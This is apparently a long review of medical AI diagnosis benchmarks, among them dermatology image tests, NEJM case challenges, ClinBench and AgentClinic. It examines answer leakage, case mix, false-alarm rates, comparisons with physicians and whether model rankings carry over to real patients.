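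Choosing questions that need the image doesn't fully prevent models from answering correctly without it. For *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), clinicians selected 175 NEJM questions that they agreed couldn't be answered without the picture. Models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing when the picture was missing. The researchers suggest that the models relied on memorised questions or on how often certain diagnoses occur. The answer options may also have helped.

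Images can matter a great deal when the text comes from patients. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of real online consultations in China, adding the images raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them. Patients seldom describe a rash well enough to settle the diagnosis, so an image can add more. This supports the idea that the text in NEJM cases supplies much of the information needed for the diagnosis, although the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring.

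### DermCase

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Rarities*, tried to make the image necessary. (This Liu is not the first author of ClinBench.) Their free-response benchmark, DermCase, has 6,354 cases with 26,030 images. They started from 90,849 case reports in 45 dermatology journals, then kept those with a permissive licence and no more than four patients.

A program split figures with several panels into single images, and a model described each one. The team removed charts and photographs taken after treatment. They then omitted the description of the skin from the question and told the test-taker to look at the images instead. For the invented patient, the question would keep the itching, the eight months and the bowel symptoms but omit the sentence about grouped blisters.

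This is a good way to prevent a description from replacing the photograph. But the questions still include other test results, and the images include microscope slides. If the invented question kept the sentence about granular IgA, a model could name the disease without looking at any picture. The main results have no text-only condition, so they don't show how often this happens. A dermatologist reviewed 50 cases and judged 86% of the questions medically sound, so seven had a fault.

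The diseases in DermCase are also less rare than the title suggests. The two most frequent diagnoses are basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which are among the most common cancers in people. Journals presumably published these cases because the tumour looked unusual or grew in an unusual place, so DermCase is better described as a test of atypical cases than of rare diseases.

An LLM judge grades the final diagnosis. Liu and colleagues also score the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases a doctor would consider. To compare disease names, they use DermLIP, a model trained on about a million skin images paired with text. Two names match if their similarity is above a threshold, and each name can be matched only once.

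Suppose that the case report on the invented patient considers bullous pemphigoid, linear IgA disease and scabies, and a model lists linear IgA disease, scabies, eczema and insect bites. Two names match, which gives these scores:

- **Precision:** 2 of the model's 4 diagnoses match, or 50%.
- **Recall:** the model found 2 of the report's 3 diagnoses, or 67%.
- **F1**, which combines the two: 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 57%.
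- **Jaccard index**, the matches divided by all the different diagnoses on either list: 2 / (4 + 3 − 2) = 40%.

A long list makes high recall easier and high precision harder. The report's list is also an incomplete standard, because eczema might be a sensible suggestion that the author didn't mention.

Three dermatologists helped check the similarity measure. When they chose which of two diseases was closer to a third, DermLIP matched their choice 78.0% of the time and BERTScore 52.7%, where chance would give 50%. On a set of 50 cases, their similarity ratings had a modest correlation with DermLIP (0.35) and almost none with BERTScore (−0.01). This is another reason to distrust CUPCase's free-response scores, which use BERTScore.

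The team tested 22 open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The table shows results for five of them. Another LLM judge assigns the reasoning score, which is out of 100 and covers medical knowledge, reading of the images and test results, the differential diagnosis and the overall argument.

| Model | Correct final diagnosis | Differential diagnosis (F1) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
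| MedGemma 27B | 26.1% | 44.0% | 56.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 7B | 20.6% | 28.5% | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 15.4% | 35.5% | 44.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 13.0% | 42.0% | 37.6 |
| InternVL2.5-2B-MPO | 4.3% | 29.9% | 25.9 |

LLaVA-1.6 had the second-highest diagnostic accuracy of the 22 models but the lowest reasoning score. It may often have named the right disease without explaining why, or one of the judges may have scored it incorrectly. Its accuracy ranking is hard to trust without a human check of its answers.

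Liu and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to classify the errors in 1,100 failed answers. Misreading the image was the most common type, at 26.9%. However, DeepSeek-R1 doesn't accept images, so it could only compare each answer with a written reference. If a model described something real that the reference left out, DeepSeek-R1 couldn't verify it.

The paper didn't test the strongest commercial models, so 26.1% isn't the limit of what AI can do on these cases. MedGemma 4B scored 13.0% on them, compared with 71.8% on common skin conditions. The paper attributes the drop to the rarity of the diseases, but the 71.8% comes from a multiple-choice test with four options.

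### Where DermMCQA comes from

DermMCQA is a dermatology test from Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which calls it US-Derm MCQA. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses the shorter name. The data are private and consist of patient images rather than case reports, with one image for each of 1,996 patients whom American primary care doctors had referred to dermatologists online. Dermatologists made the diagnoses from the images and accompanying information, and the diagnoses cover 136 conditions.

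For each image, Google combined the correct diagnosis with three others chosen at random from the same dataset. For the invented patient, the distractors could be hair loss, a fungal nail infection and a mole. Anyone who can see that the photograph shows an itchy-looking rash on an elbow would then choose correctly.

Random distractors reward even a rough sense of what the picture shows. Suppose a model can sort photographs perfectly into five equally large groups of conditions but can't tell the conditions within a group apart. It rejects every distractor from another group and guesses among the remaining options. Each distractor has a 20% chance of coming from the right group, so the expected accuracy is:

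(1 − 0.8⁴) / (4 × 0.2) = 74%

This is slightly more than MedGemma 4B's 71.8%. MedGemma may well distinguish skin diseases more finely than the imaginary model does, but its score doesn't show that. If all three distractors came from the same group as the key, the imaginary model's score would fall to 25%. *DermoGPT* (2026) comes closer to this by favoring distractors closely related to the key in a classification of skin diseases.

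The 71.8% and 13.0% come from tests that differ in format, distractors, type of image and case mix, so the effect of rarity can't be separated from the rest. Liu and colleagues also describe the 71.8% as a result on 79 classes, but in Google's report the 79 conditions belong to a separate test of an image encoder. LLM Stats' *DermMCQA* page wrongly lists the benchmark as a text benchmark and links to an unrelated paper on cleaning dermatology datasets.

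### Hospital consultations

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues at Yale (2026) tested models on less selected material. They used three public image collections and 5,811 consultations with hospital dermatologists between 2014 and 2023. All the tests were free-response. A model listed three diagnoses and got credit if an LLM judge decided that one of them matched the reference.

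| Material | MedGemma 4B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SCIN (photographs taken by patients) | 39.5% | 48.6% |
| DermNet (public collection) | 26.6% | 42.3% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (public collection) | 20.0% | 32.4% |
| Hospital consultations, images only | 13.4% | 24.7% |
| Hospital consultations, images and referral note | 28.8% | 38.9% |

Both models did worse on the hospital images than on any public collection. The question format was the same, so the lack of answer options can't explain the drop. But the photographs differed, and some of the hospital ones had poor lighting or showed several skin problems at once. Severe conditions were also more common, making up 44% of the hospital cases and about 19% of the public ones.

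Severity alone does not fully explain GPT-4.1's fall from 42.3% on DermNet to 24.7% in the hospital. Even if it got every severe DermNet case wrong, it must have got about 52% of the others right to reach its score. The same accuracy on severe and non-severe cases would give 29% in the hospital. The remaining gap could come from other differences in case mix, from image quality or from the reference diagnoses, and the study doesn't separate these.

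Adding the referral note helped every model, most of all when the note already suggested a diagnosis. GPT-4.1 rose from 23.1% to 46.6% with those notes, and from 23.5% to 32.2% with notes that only described the patient. Referral notes also contain wrong suspicions, which case reports tend to leave out, so they can be used to test whether a wrong suspicion misleads a model.

The notes sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Among the cases GPT-4.1 had solved from the images, this happened in 23% when the note suggested a diagnosis and 33% when it didn't. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts. The highest figure was 84%, for SkinGPT-4, but that model had solved less than 2% of all cases from the images. The other numbers in the same table fit only if the 84% is a share of those solved cases.

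### Photographs taken by patients

SCIN consists of 5,033 cases that members of the public submitted with photographs, usually from a phone. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three models with the dermatologists who had labelled these cases. The comparison required cases that three dermatologists had reviewed and for which each diagnosis could be matched to the dermatologist who wrote it. Only 78 cases qualified, and they were harder than average.

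For each case, they held out one dermatologist, compared that person's diagnoses with those of the other two, and repeated this for each of the three. The models had to meet the same standard and could list only as many diagnoses as the held-out dermatologist. These are the results with photographs only:

| Measure | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
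| Any diagnosis is on a colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First choice is on a colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First choice matches the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the dermatologists about as much as they agreed with each other, at least on the stricter measures. With 78 cases, though, differences of several points could be due to chance. Dolphin and Knowles estimate that Claude lost about five points on the strictest measure because some of its more specific answers didn't fit any of SCIN's categories.

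A dermatologist's first choice matched their colleagues' combined first choice in fewer than 30% of cases. If a benchmark used one dermatologist's opinion of a photograph as the answer key, an equally good dermatologist would often be marked wrong. Case reports with a biopsy largely avoid this problem.

Adding information such as the patient's age and symptoms raised all of Claude's scores, by up to 7 points, and lowered all of Gemini's, by about 4. These changes are too small to generalise from 78 cases, but they are a reason not to assume that more text always helps.

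Dolphin and Knowles cite work by Rikhye and colleagues, who compared photographs taken by patients and clinicians and found that differences in the mix of skin conditions hurt AI systems' performance more than image quality did. The Yale results fit this, since both models did better on patients' photographs than on the hospital's, so phone photographs are not necessarily the main difficulty.

Researchers could separate the effects of question format, image quality and case mix by changing one at a time. To test format, they could ask about the same photographs with and without answer options. To test image quality, they could photograph the same patients with a phone and a clinic camera. To test case mix, they could compare published cases with consecutive patients from one clinic, keeping the format and kind of camera the same.

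### Physicians with a model's help

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when physicians see a model's answer. Their system, CORA, searches medical sources and answers with citations. They tested it on exam questions and on DermCaseQA, a new set of 998 free-response questions from dermatology case reports published in 2025 or later.

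A language model turned case reports into 1,538 questions for DermCaseQA, and a second check by the same model removed 457 of them (30%) because they leaked the answer. The check also removed questions that needed a figure and those that the model answered wrongly. DermCaseQA therefore excludes the cases that depend most on looking at the skin, and the model has already chosen the keyed answer to every question that remains.

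This may be why its scores are so much higher than DermCase's. On the 437 questions for which CORA's search found enough evidence, GPT-5 scored 77.1% without CORA, and even Gemma 3, from the family on which Google built MedGemma, scored 37.5%. The best model on DermCase scored 26.1%. Both sets use free response and recent dermatology literature, but DermCase also tests the ability to interpret images, while the other set mostly tests reading.

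The researchers tested physicians on the exam questions, which have answer options and mostly don't need an image. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers or looked them up without CORA, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from CORA.

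Physicians gave up a right answer more often when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These are small numbers, and the physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a citation convincing because the answer had already persuaded them.

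## What a score says about diagnosing real patients

Suppose a model chooses dermatitis herpetiformis for the invented patient and scores well on the rest of the benchmark. Concluding that it would diagnose real patients well requires several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The model would score about the same on other published cases | The test had too few cases |
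| A model that outscores doctors is better at diagnosis | The doctors were working outside their specialty, or weren't trying |
| Doing well on published cases means doing well in a clinic | Most clinic patients have none of the diseases in the benchmark |
| A model that solves a finished vignette could have collected the facts in it | Someone else asked the questions and chose the tests |
| A right answer comes from good reasoning | The model guessed or recognised a pattern |
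| The model with the higher score is the better one to use | The clinic needs skills that the benchmark doesn't test |

### Twenty cases, 200 answers

*Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers* (Litwin and Parente, 2026) tested the model on 20 NEJM case challenges, each with six options. Claude received the text and images of each case ten times and answered correctly in 99 of the 200 attempts (49.5%).

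Claude answered each of the 20 cases ten times. It was right all ten times on nine cases, nine times on one case and never on the other ten. Repeating a case therefore added almost no information about how Claude would do on a different case. The study is closer to a test in which Claude solved 10 of 20 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70%. Treating the 200 answers as independent would narrow the interval to about 43% to 56%.

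A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that *n* cases with *m* attempts each are worth:

effective number = *n* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between two answers to the same case. It is 0 if one answer is no guide to the next and 1 if both are always right or both wrong. For Claude it was about 0.98, so the 200 answers were worth about 20. Only more cases would narrow the interval much:

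| Cases | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 897 (the MedCaseReasoning test set) | 47% to 53% |
| 2,014 (ClinBench) | 48% to 52% |

These intervals account only for chance variation in which cases were in the test. A benchmark with 2,014 vignettes that leak their answers would give a narrow interval around an inflated score.

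Testing a model repeatedly on the same cases measures its consistency, but the way researchers report the results can make the same model look better or worse. Wu and colleagues give "10-shot" accuracy for MedCaseReasoning, which appears to count a case as solved if any of ten attempts is right. OpenAI's o3 scored 64.5% on this measure but 47.0% with a single attempt. The single-attempt figure is more useful, because a doctor who received ten different answers would still have to work out which one was right. For ClinBench, Liu and colleagues instead reported the worst result over up to 16 attempts. GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B did better on this measure when they reasoned before answering.

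### Which humans the model beat

On the same 20 cases, readers on the NEJM website were right 27.4% of the time. Claude's odds of a correct answer were 2.79 times theirs, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 7.01. For a case that 27.4% of readers solve, that interval puts Claude's accuracy between 29% and 73%. Claude was probably better than the readers, but the interval is too wide to tell by how much.

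It is also unclear who the readers were. A median of 7,576 people answered each case, so their average is precise, but Litwin and Parente took the percentages from the website, and their methods section does not cover the readers' training, how long they spent or whether they looked anything up. Some may have been specialists, and others may have clicked on any option to see the results.

Random clicking would matter a great deal because the readers' average was only about 11 percentage points above the chance level of 16.7%. If half of them had clicked at random, the rest would have been right 38% of the time. If three-quarters had, the rest would have been right about 60% of the time, which is better than Claude. Nobody knows the true share, so the result supports the claim that Claude did better than the average click on the website, but not that it did better than doctors. Litwin and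 Parente call for a comparison with licensed physicians.

Claude and the readers tended to fail on the same cases. Claude was right in 74% of its attempts at the 12 cases that more than a quarter of readers solved, and in 12.5% at the other eight. Those eight may be hard for anyone, or they may have a tempting distractor or too little evidence in the text.

ClinBench has a better-defined comparison group. Liu and colleagues recruited attending-level physicians from five specialties at one hospital in Shenzhen. Each answered questions from their own specialty and from another field, with 50 questions per field. They could consult textbooks and medical literature but not AI tools. The table shows simple averages over the fields. GPT-5's averages use its published scores on all the questions in the same fields.

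| Fields | Physicians | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The physicians' own (5 fields) | 80.8% | 49.6% |
| Outside their specialty (5 fields) | 20.4% | 49.6% |
| All ten | 50.6% | 49.6% |

GPT-5 matched the physicians overall, but it scored 31 points below them on questions within their specialty and 29 points above them on questions outside it. The overall average is the least informative of these results because it depends on giving each physician equal numbers of both kinds of question. A cardiologist who suspects a disease of the jaw would refer the patient, so the within-specialty result in the first row is the fairest comparison for hospital care. The second row matters more where no specialist is available, though a family doctor would be a better comparison there than a cardiologist answering dental questions.

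The physicians' scores may come from as few as five people, in which case they are weak evidence of how other doctors would do. Because the cases came from PubMed Central, a physician searching the literature could have found the original report. This probably didn't happen often, since the physicians' scores outside their own fields were not far above the 12% expected from guessing.

### Patients who have none of the listed diseases

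Every patient in a multiple-choice benchmark has one of the listed diseases, whereas most people who come to a clinic with an itchy rash have something common, and some have nothing that needs a diagnosis. Accuracy on the benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a model would diagnose a disease in patients who don't have it (its false-alarm rate).

False alarms matter most for the rare diseases that case reports favour. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 patients at a clinic has a certain disease. A model detects 90% of those who have it and wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of everyone else. Here are the expected results for a million patients:

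| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model diagnoses it | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Model doesn't | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| **Total** | **100** | **999,900** | **1,000,000** |

Only 90 of the 10,089 positive diagnoses (0.9%) are correct. The model is still correct for 99% of the patients, but a model that never diagnosed the disease would be correct for 99.99% of them.

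The result depends heavily on where the model is used. In a referral clinic where 1 in 100 patients has the disease, 48% of the same model's positive diagnoses would be right. In the first clinic, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000, for half of the positive diagnoses to be right. A benchmark containing only sick patients can't distinguish a model with a 1% false-alarm rate from one with a 0.009% rate.

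The ClinBench paper reports "specificity", which normally means the share of people without a disease whom a test correctly identifies as not having it. Liu and colleagues use the term for the share of wrong answer options that the model rejects. Their figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model would recognize that a healthy person has no disease.

The published values, 33% to 52% for the text version, don't fit that definition either. A model that picks one of six options rejects at least four of the five wrong ones, so its specificity can't be below 80%, and the minimum is higher with more options. The values must have come from some other calculation, and readers should not treat them as a clinical measure.

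The mix of diseases also affects accuracy among patients who are ill. GPT-5 scored 36.1% on ClinBench's 129 rare-disease cases and 51.5% on the others. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 14 points lower on the rare diseases. Accuracy might therefore be higher in a clinic that sees mostly common diseases than on the benchmark, although the Yale dermatology study found lower accuracy on hospital patients than on public image collections.

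Test sets can include people who don't need urgent care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 clinician-written vignettes, ranging from non-urgent complaints to emergencies. The task was to judge how urgently each patient needed care. The tool performed worst at the two extremes and underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. Because the vignettes covered both extremes, the researchers could check for overestimates of urgency as well as underestimates. However, the patients were invented and their proportions chosen, so a clinic would still have to weight the error rates by its own case mix.

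### Work that the vignette has already done

Before the invented patient's case becomes a vignette, someone has to ask how long she has had the rash and look for blisters she hasn't scratched open. If the vignette includes the biopsy, someone also has to decide to do it and know to take the sample from normal-looking skin beside a blister. The model gets the results without having to make these decisions.

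*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes clinical decisions as a repeated process in which physicians take a history, order tests and reason over the results until they are confident enough to act. Sometimes the best decision is to wait, which isn't an option when a question lists only four diseases. For example, a doctor who sees an itchy rash with no intact blisters might ask the patient to come back when a new blister appears.

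A single answer key also suits a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy better than it suits the choice of what to do next. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* argues that different lines of reasoning can lead to different but reasonable decisions, especially when doctors weigh risks against a patient's preferences. The reasoning still has to be safe and based on evidence.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. These were teaching cases rather than case reports. Each came in steps, with questions about the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Most models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where models often failed more than 80% of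 the time.

That figure probably overstates the gap. Models had to select every correct option, and any omission or wrong selection counted as a failure. If a model judges each of eight options correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all eight right on only about 20% of questions and fail the other 80%. When the researchers ran a regression on accuracy instead of failure rates, models scored about 21 points higher on the final diagnosis questions than on the differential questions.

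Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. Their results fit this, but the final diagnosis question would also be easier for anyone because it comes after the test results. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear whether they would show a smaller gap between the earlier steps and the final diagnosis. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings switched off, which may have lowered some models' scores. The study still shows that a model can score high on the final diagnosis, the only question most case-report benchmarks ask, and do much worse on the earlier steps.

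In *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays the doctor and must gather information itself, with up to 20 turns to question a patient and request tests. Other models play the patient, report the test results and judge the final diagnosis. One version uses 120 NEJM cases without their answer options.

| Doctor model | Image provided at the start | Image only on request |
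|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.0% | 6.1% |

Each model scored only about two points lower when it had to ask for the image. Either the models usually asked for it, or the image helped them little.

When GPT-4 was wrong, its answer was one of the removed options 60% of the time, or in about 43% of all cases. If it had kept those answers when shown the options, it could have scored at most 57%, even if seeing the options had corrected all its other mistakes. This is good evidence that the NEJM distractors are plausible. It also suggests that many of the failures weren't just differences in wording or level of detail.

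Incomplete information explains some of the failures in this kind of test. In a sample of dialogues based on MedQA exam questions, GPT-4 uncovered an average of 67% of the relevant facts, 72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. That difference is fairly small, so GPT-4 must also have made mistakes with the facts it had. Cutting the number of turns from 20 to 10 lowered its accuracy from 52% to 25%, partly because it sometimes gave no diagnosis at all.

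The models that played the doctor in AgentClinic are now old. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 current models on 333 clinician-written tasks, each with a virtual patient and clinical tools. Diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%, but even the best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, succeeded on fewer than 30% of the tasks. Each task has its own criteria for success, so a model can name the right disease and still fail.

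The gap between 90.7% and 30% depends on how strict those criteria are, and it would be easier to interpret if practising doctors were scored under the same rules. The formats can be compared more directly. Some models did better when they could talk to the patient, while others, including the older models in CRAFT-MD, diagnosed well from a complete chart but much worse in conversation. A clinic can't tell from a score on finished vignettes which kind of model it is getting.

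### Right answers and good reasons

A model can reach the right answer through poor reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of GPT-4 that found faulty reasoning behind up to a third of correct diagnoses. The models in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* also answered many questions correctly without the images those questions were supposed to require.

MedCaseReasoning tests a model's reasoning by comparing it with the case report. One language model extracts the report's reasons for the diagnosis, and another checks which of them appear in the tested model's written reasoning. Reasoning recall is the share that appear. If the report on the invented patient gives reasons for rejecting scabies, bullous pemphigoid and linear IgA disease, and the tested model mentions only the first two, its recall for that case is 67%.

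In one of the real cases, a patient had psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The reported diagnosis was schizophrenia, made after ruling out a return of Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and other medical causes or substance use. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned only the possible return of Wilson disease and answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis". After training on other cases from the dataset, it covered all three alternatives and gave the right answer.

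| Model | Reasoning recall | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 32.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 17.4% |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, but it has no recall score because OpenAI doesn't release its full reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1's recall of 64% means that it left out about a third of the authors' reasons, not that a third of its own reasoning was wrong. As with DermCase's lists of diagnoses, longer answers make high recall easier, and longer reasoning did tend to have higher recall (*r* = 0.79). The measure also favours the models slightly, because Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning from a correct attempt whenever a model solved a case at least once in ten attempts.

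Case report authors also wrote their reasons with hindsight, so reasoning recall measures how closely a model's explanation resembles a published one. The measure is still useful because a doctor could check a reason such as "the drug level had not risen before the psychosis began" against the patient's chart, which isn't possible with a disease name alone.

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) say that benchmarks should assess reasoning, the safety of the process and resource use. A model that reached the right diagnosis by ordering every available test would score well on final answers but badly on resource use.

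### The argument from ranking

Case-report benchmarks are repeatable, because every model answers the same questions, and they are cheap. Liu and colleagues report paying $2.16 to run GPT-5 on all of ClinBench's text questions. The benchmarks also cover diseases that a clinical study would almost never encounter. If a disease affects 1 in 10,000 patients, researchers would have to enrol about 300,000 consecutive patients to expect 30 cases.

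Defenders can also argue that inflated scores do no harm if people use them only to choose between models. If a leaked name helps every model, the better ones will usually still score higher. The experiment with hospital records supports this, because hindsight raised the agents' scores but barely changed their ranking. The argument is weaker for faults that help only some models, such as contamination.

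Model rankings carry over from one set of published cases to another. Wu and colleagues tested seven models on MedCaseReasoning and on 302 NEJM case conferences. With ten attempts per case, the models ranked in the same order on both sets. With one attempt, only the bottom three changed places. However, both sets use published cases and free-response answers, so they probably share many biases.

Rao and colleagues' results also support the argument, although they use the results for a different purpose. They propose replacing average accuracy with a score that rewards balanced performance. To calculate it, they plot a model's accuracy in five domains as the corners of a pentagon, then divide the pentagon's area by that of the largest possible one. The models scored from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than their average accuracies of 81% to 90%.

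Most of the extra spread comes from the score's geometry. A model with the same accuracy *x* in all five areas gets a score of *x*², so accuracies of 81% and 90% become 0.66 and 0.81. The new score put the models in almost the same order as plain accuracy (rank correlation 0.98, where 1 means an identical order), so plain accuracy would have worked nearly as well for choosing a model from this list.

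Rankings are less stable when the task changes. In AgentClinic, Schmidgall and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary MedQA questions only weakly predicted accuracy when the same kind of case became a conversation. They also ran the conversations with cases from hospital records. The rank correlation between the 11 models' scores on the exam-case and hospital-case conversations is 0.73, calculated from the published scores. In this experiment, whether the model had to collect the information itself seems to have affected the ranking more than the source of the cases did.

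AgentClinic is an uncertain standard too, because some models may have scored low from being bad at the simulation's format. On its exam cases, GPT-4o scored slightly lower than the older GPT-3.5, and letting Llama 3 keep notes between patients raised that model's accuracy by up to 92% in relative terms.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also found that rankings changed with the task. It tested ten models on Chinese-language material at three levels. Scores were 0.975 to 0.997 on guideline knowledge, 0.292 to 0.658 on standardised cases and 0.182 to 0.447 on scenarios based on real laboratory data. Changes in rank between guideline knowledge and the other two levels are weak evidence against the ranking argument, because all ten models scored so close to the maximum on guideline knowledge that small differences could decide their order.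 Changes between the standardised cases and the laboratory-data scenarios would be more informative.

Small gaps between models on case-report benchmarks can fall within the margin of error. On ClinBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.6% and GPT-5 51.5%. If exactly one of the two was right on 30% of the questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.4 points, so a 1.1-point gap doesn't show which is better. Both models' leads over Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 23.7%, are large enough to show a difference, but few clinics would need a benchmark to choose between models that far apart.

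The most relevant evidence would compare how models rank on a benchmark with how they rank on real patients. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, which covered several hospitals, provides a little of this evidence. In that study, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o did better at diagnosis and record analysis than their general-purpose counterparts. ClinBench also ranks DeepSeek-R1 above DeepSeek-V3.1, but only by 44.8% to 44.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

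JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, describes a study of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. A model and attending physicians assessed the patients on arrival, at first contact with a physician and on admission. Two doctors scored the assessments without knowing which were the model's, and the model matched or exceeded the physicians at every stage.

This result is evidence that good scores don't come only from flaws in the benchmarks. The patients were not chosen for publication, and the text at each stage came from their health records at that point, so hindsight was less likely to affect it. But hospital staff had still asked the questions and recorded the answers. One model's success also can't show whether a benchmark ranks several models correctly.

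*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient. It cites four studies from 2024 to 2026 that found a large gap between test results and performance in use. It also argues that even a well-designed benchmark cannot settle some assumptions, such as the assumption that a test outcome stands in for a real one.

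*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) presents a checklist for medical benchmarks. One item scores the evidence linking results to clinical performance from 0 to 2. A benchmark gets one point if its builders discuss the link in theory and two if they provide preliminary evidence, such as a small clinical validation, so even full marks would leave the ranking argument largely untested.

A hospital could test whether models rank the same on a case-report benchmark as on real patients by running them on both the benchmark and stored records from consecutive patients, cut off at the moment of the first decision. The number of models matters as much as the number of patients. With five models, only an identical order would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while with ten, a rank correlation of about 0.65 would be enough.
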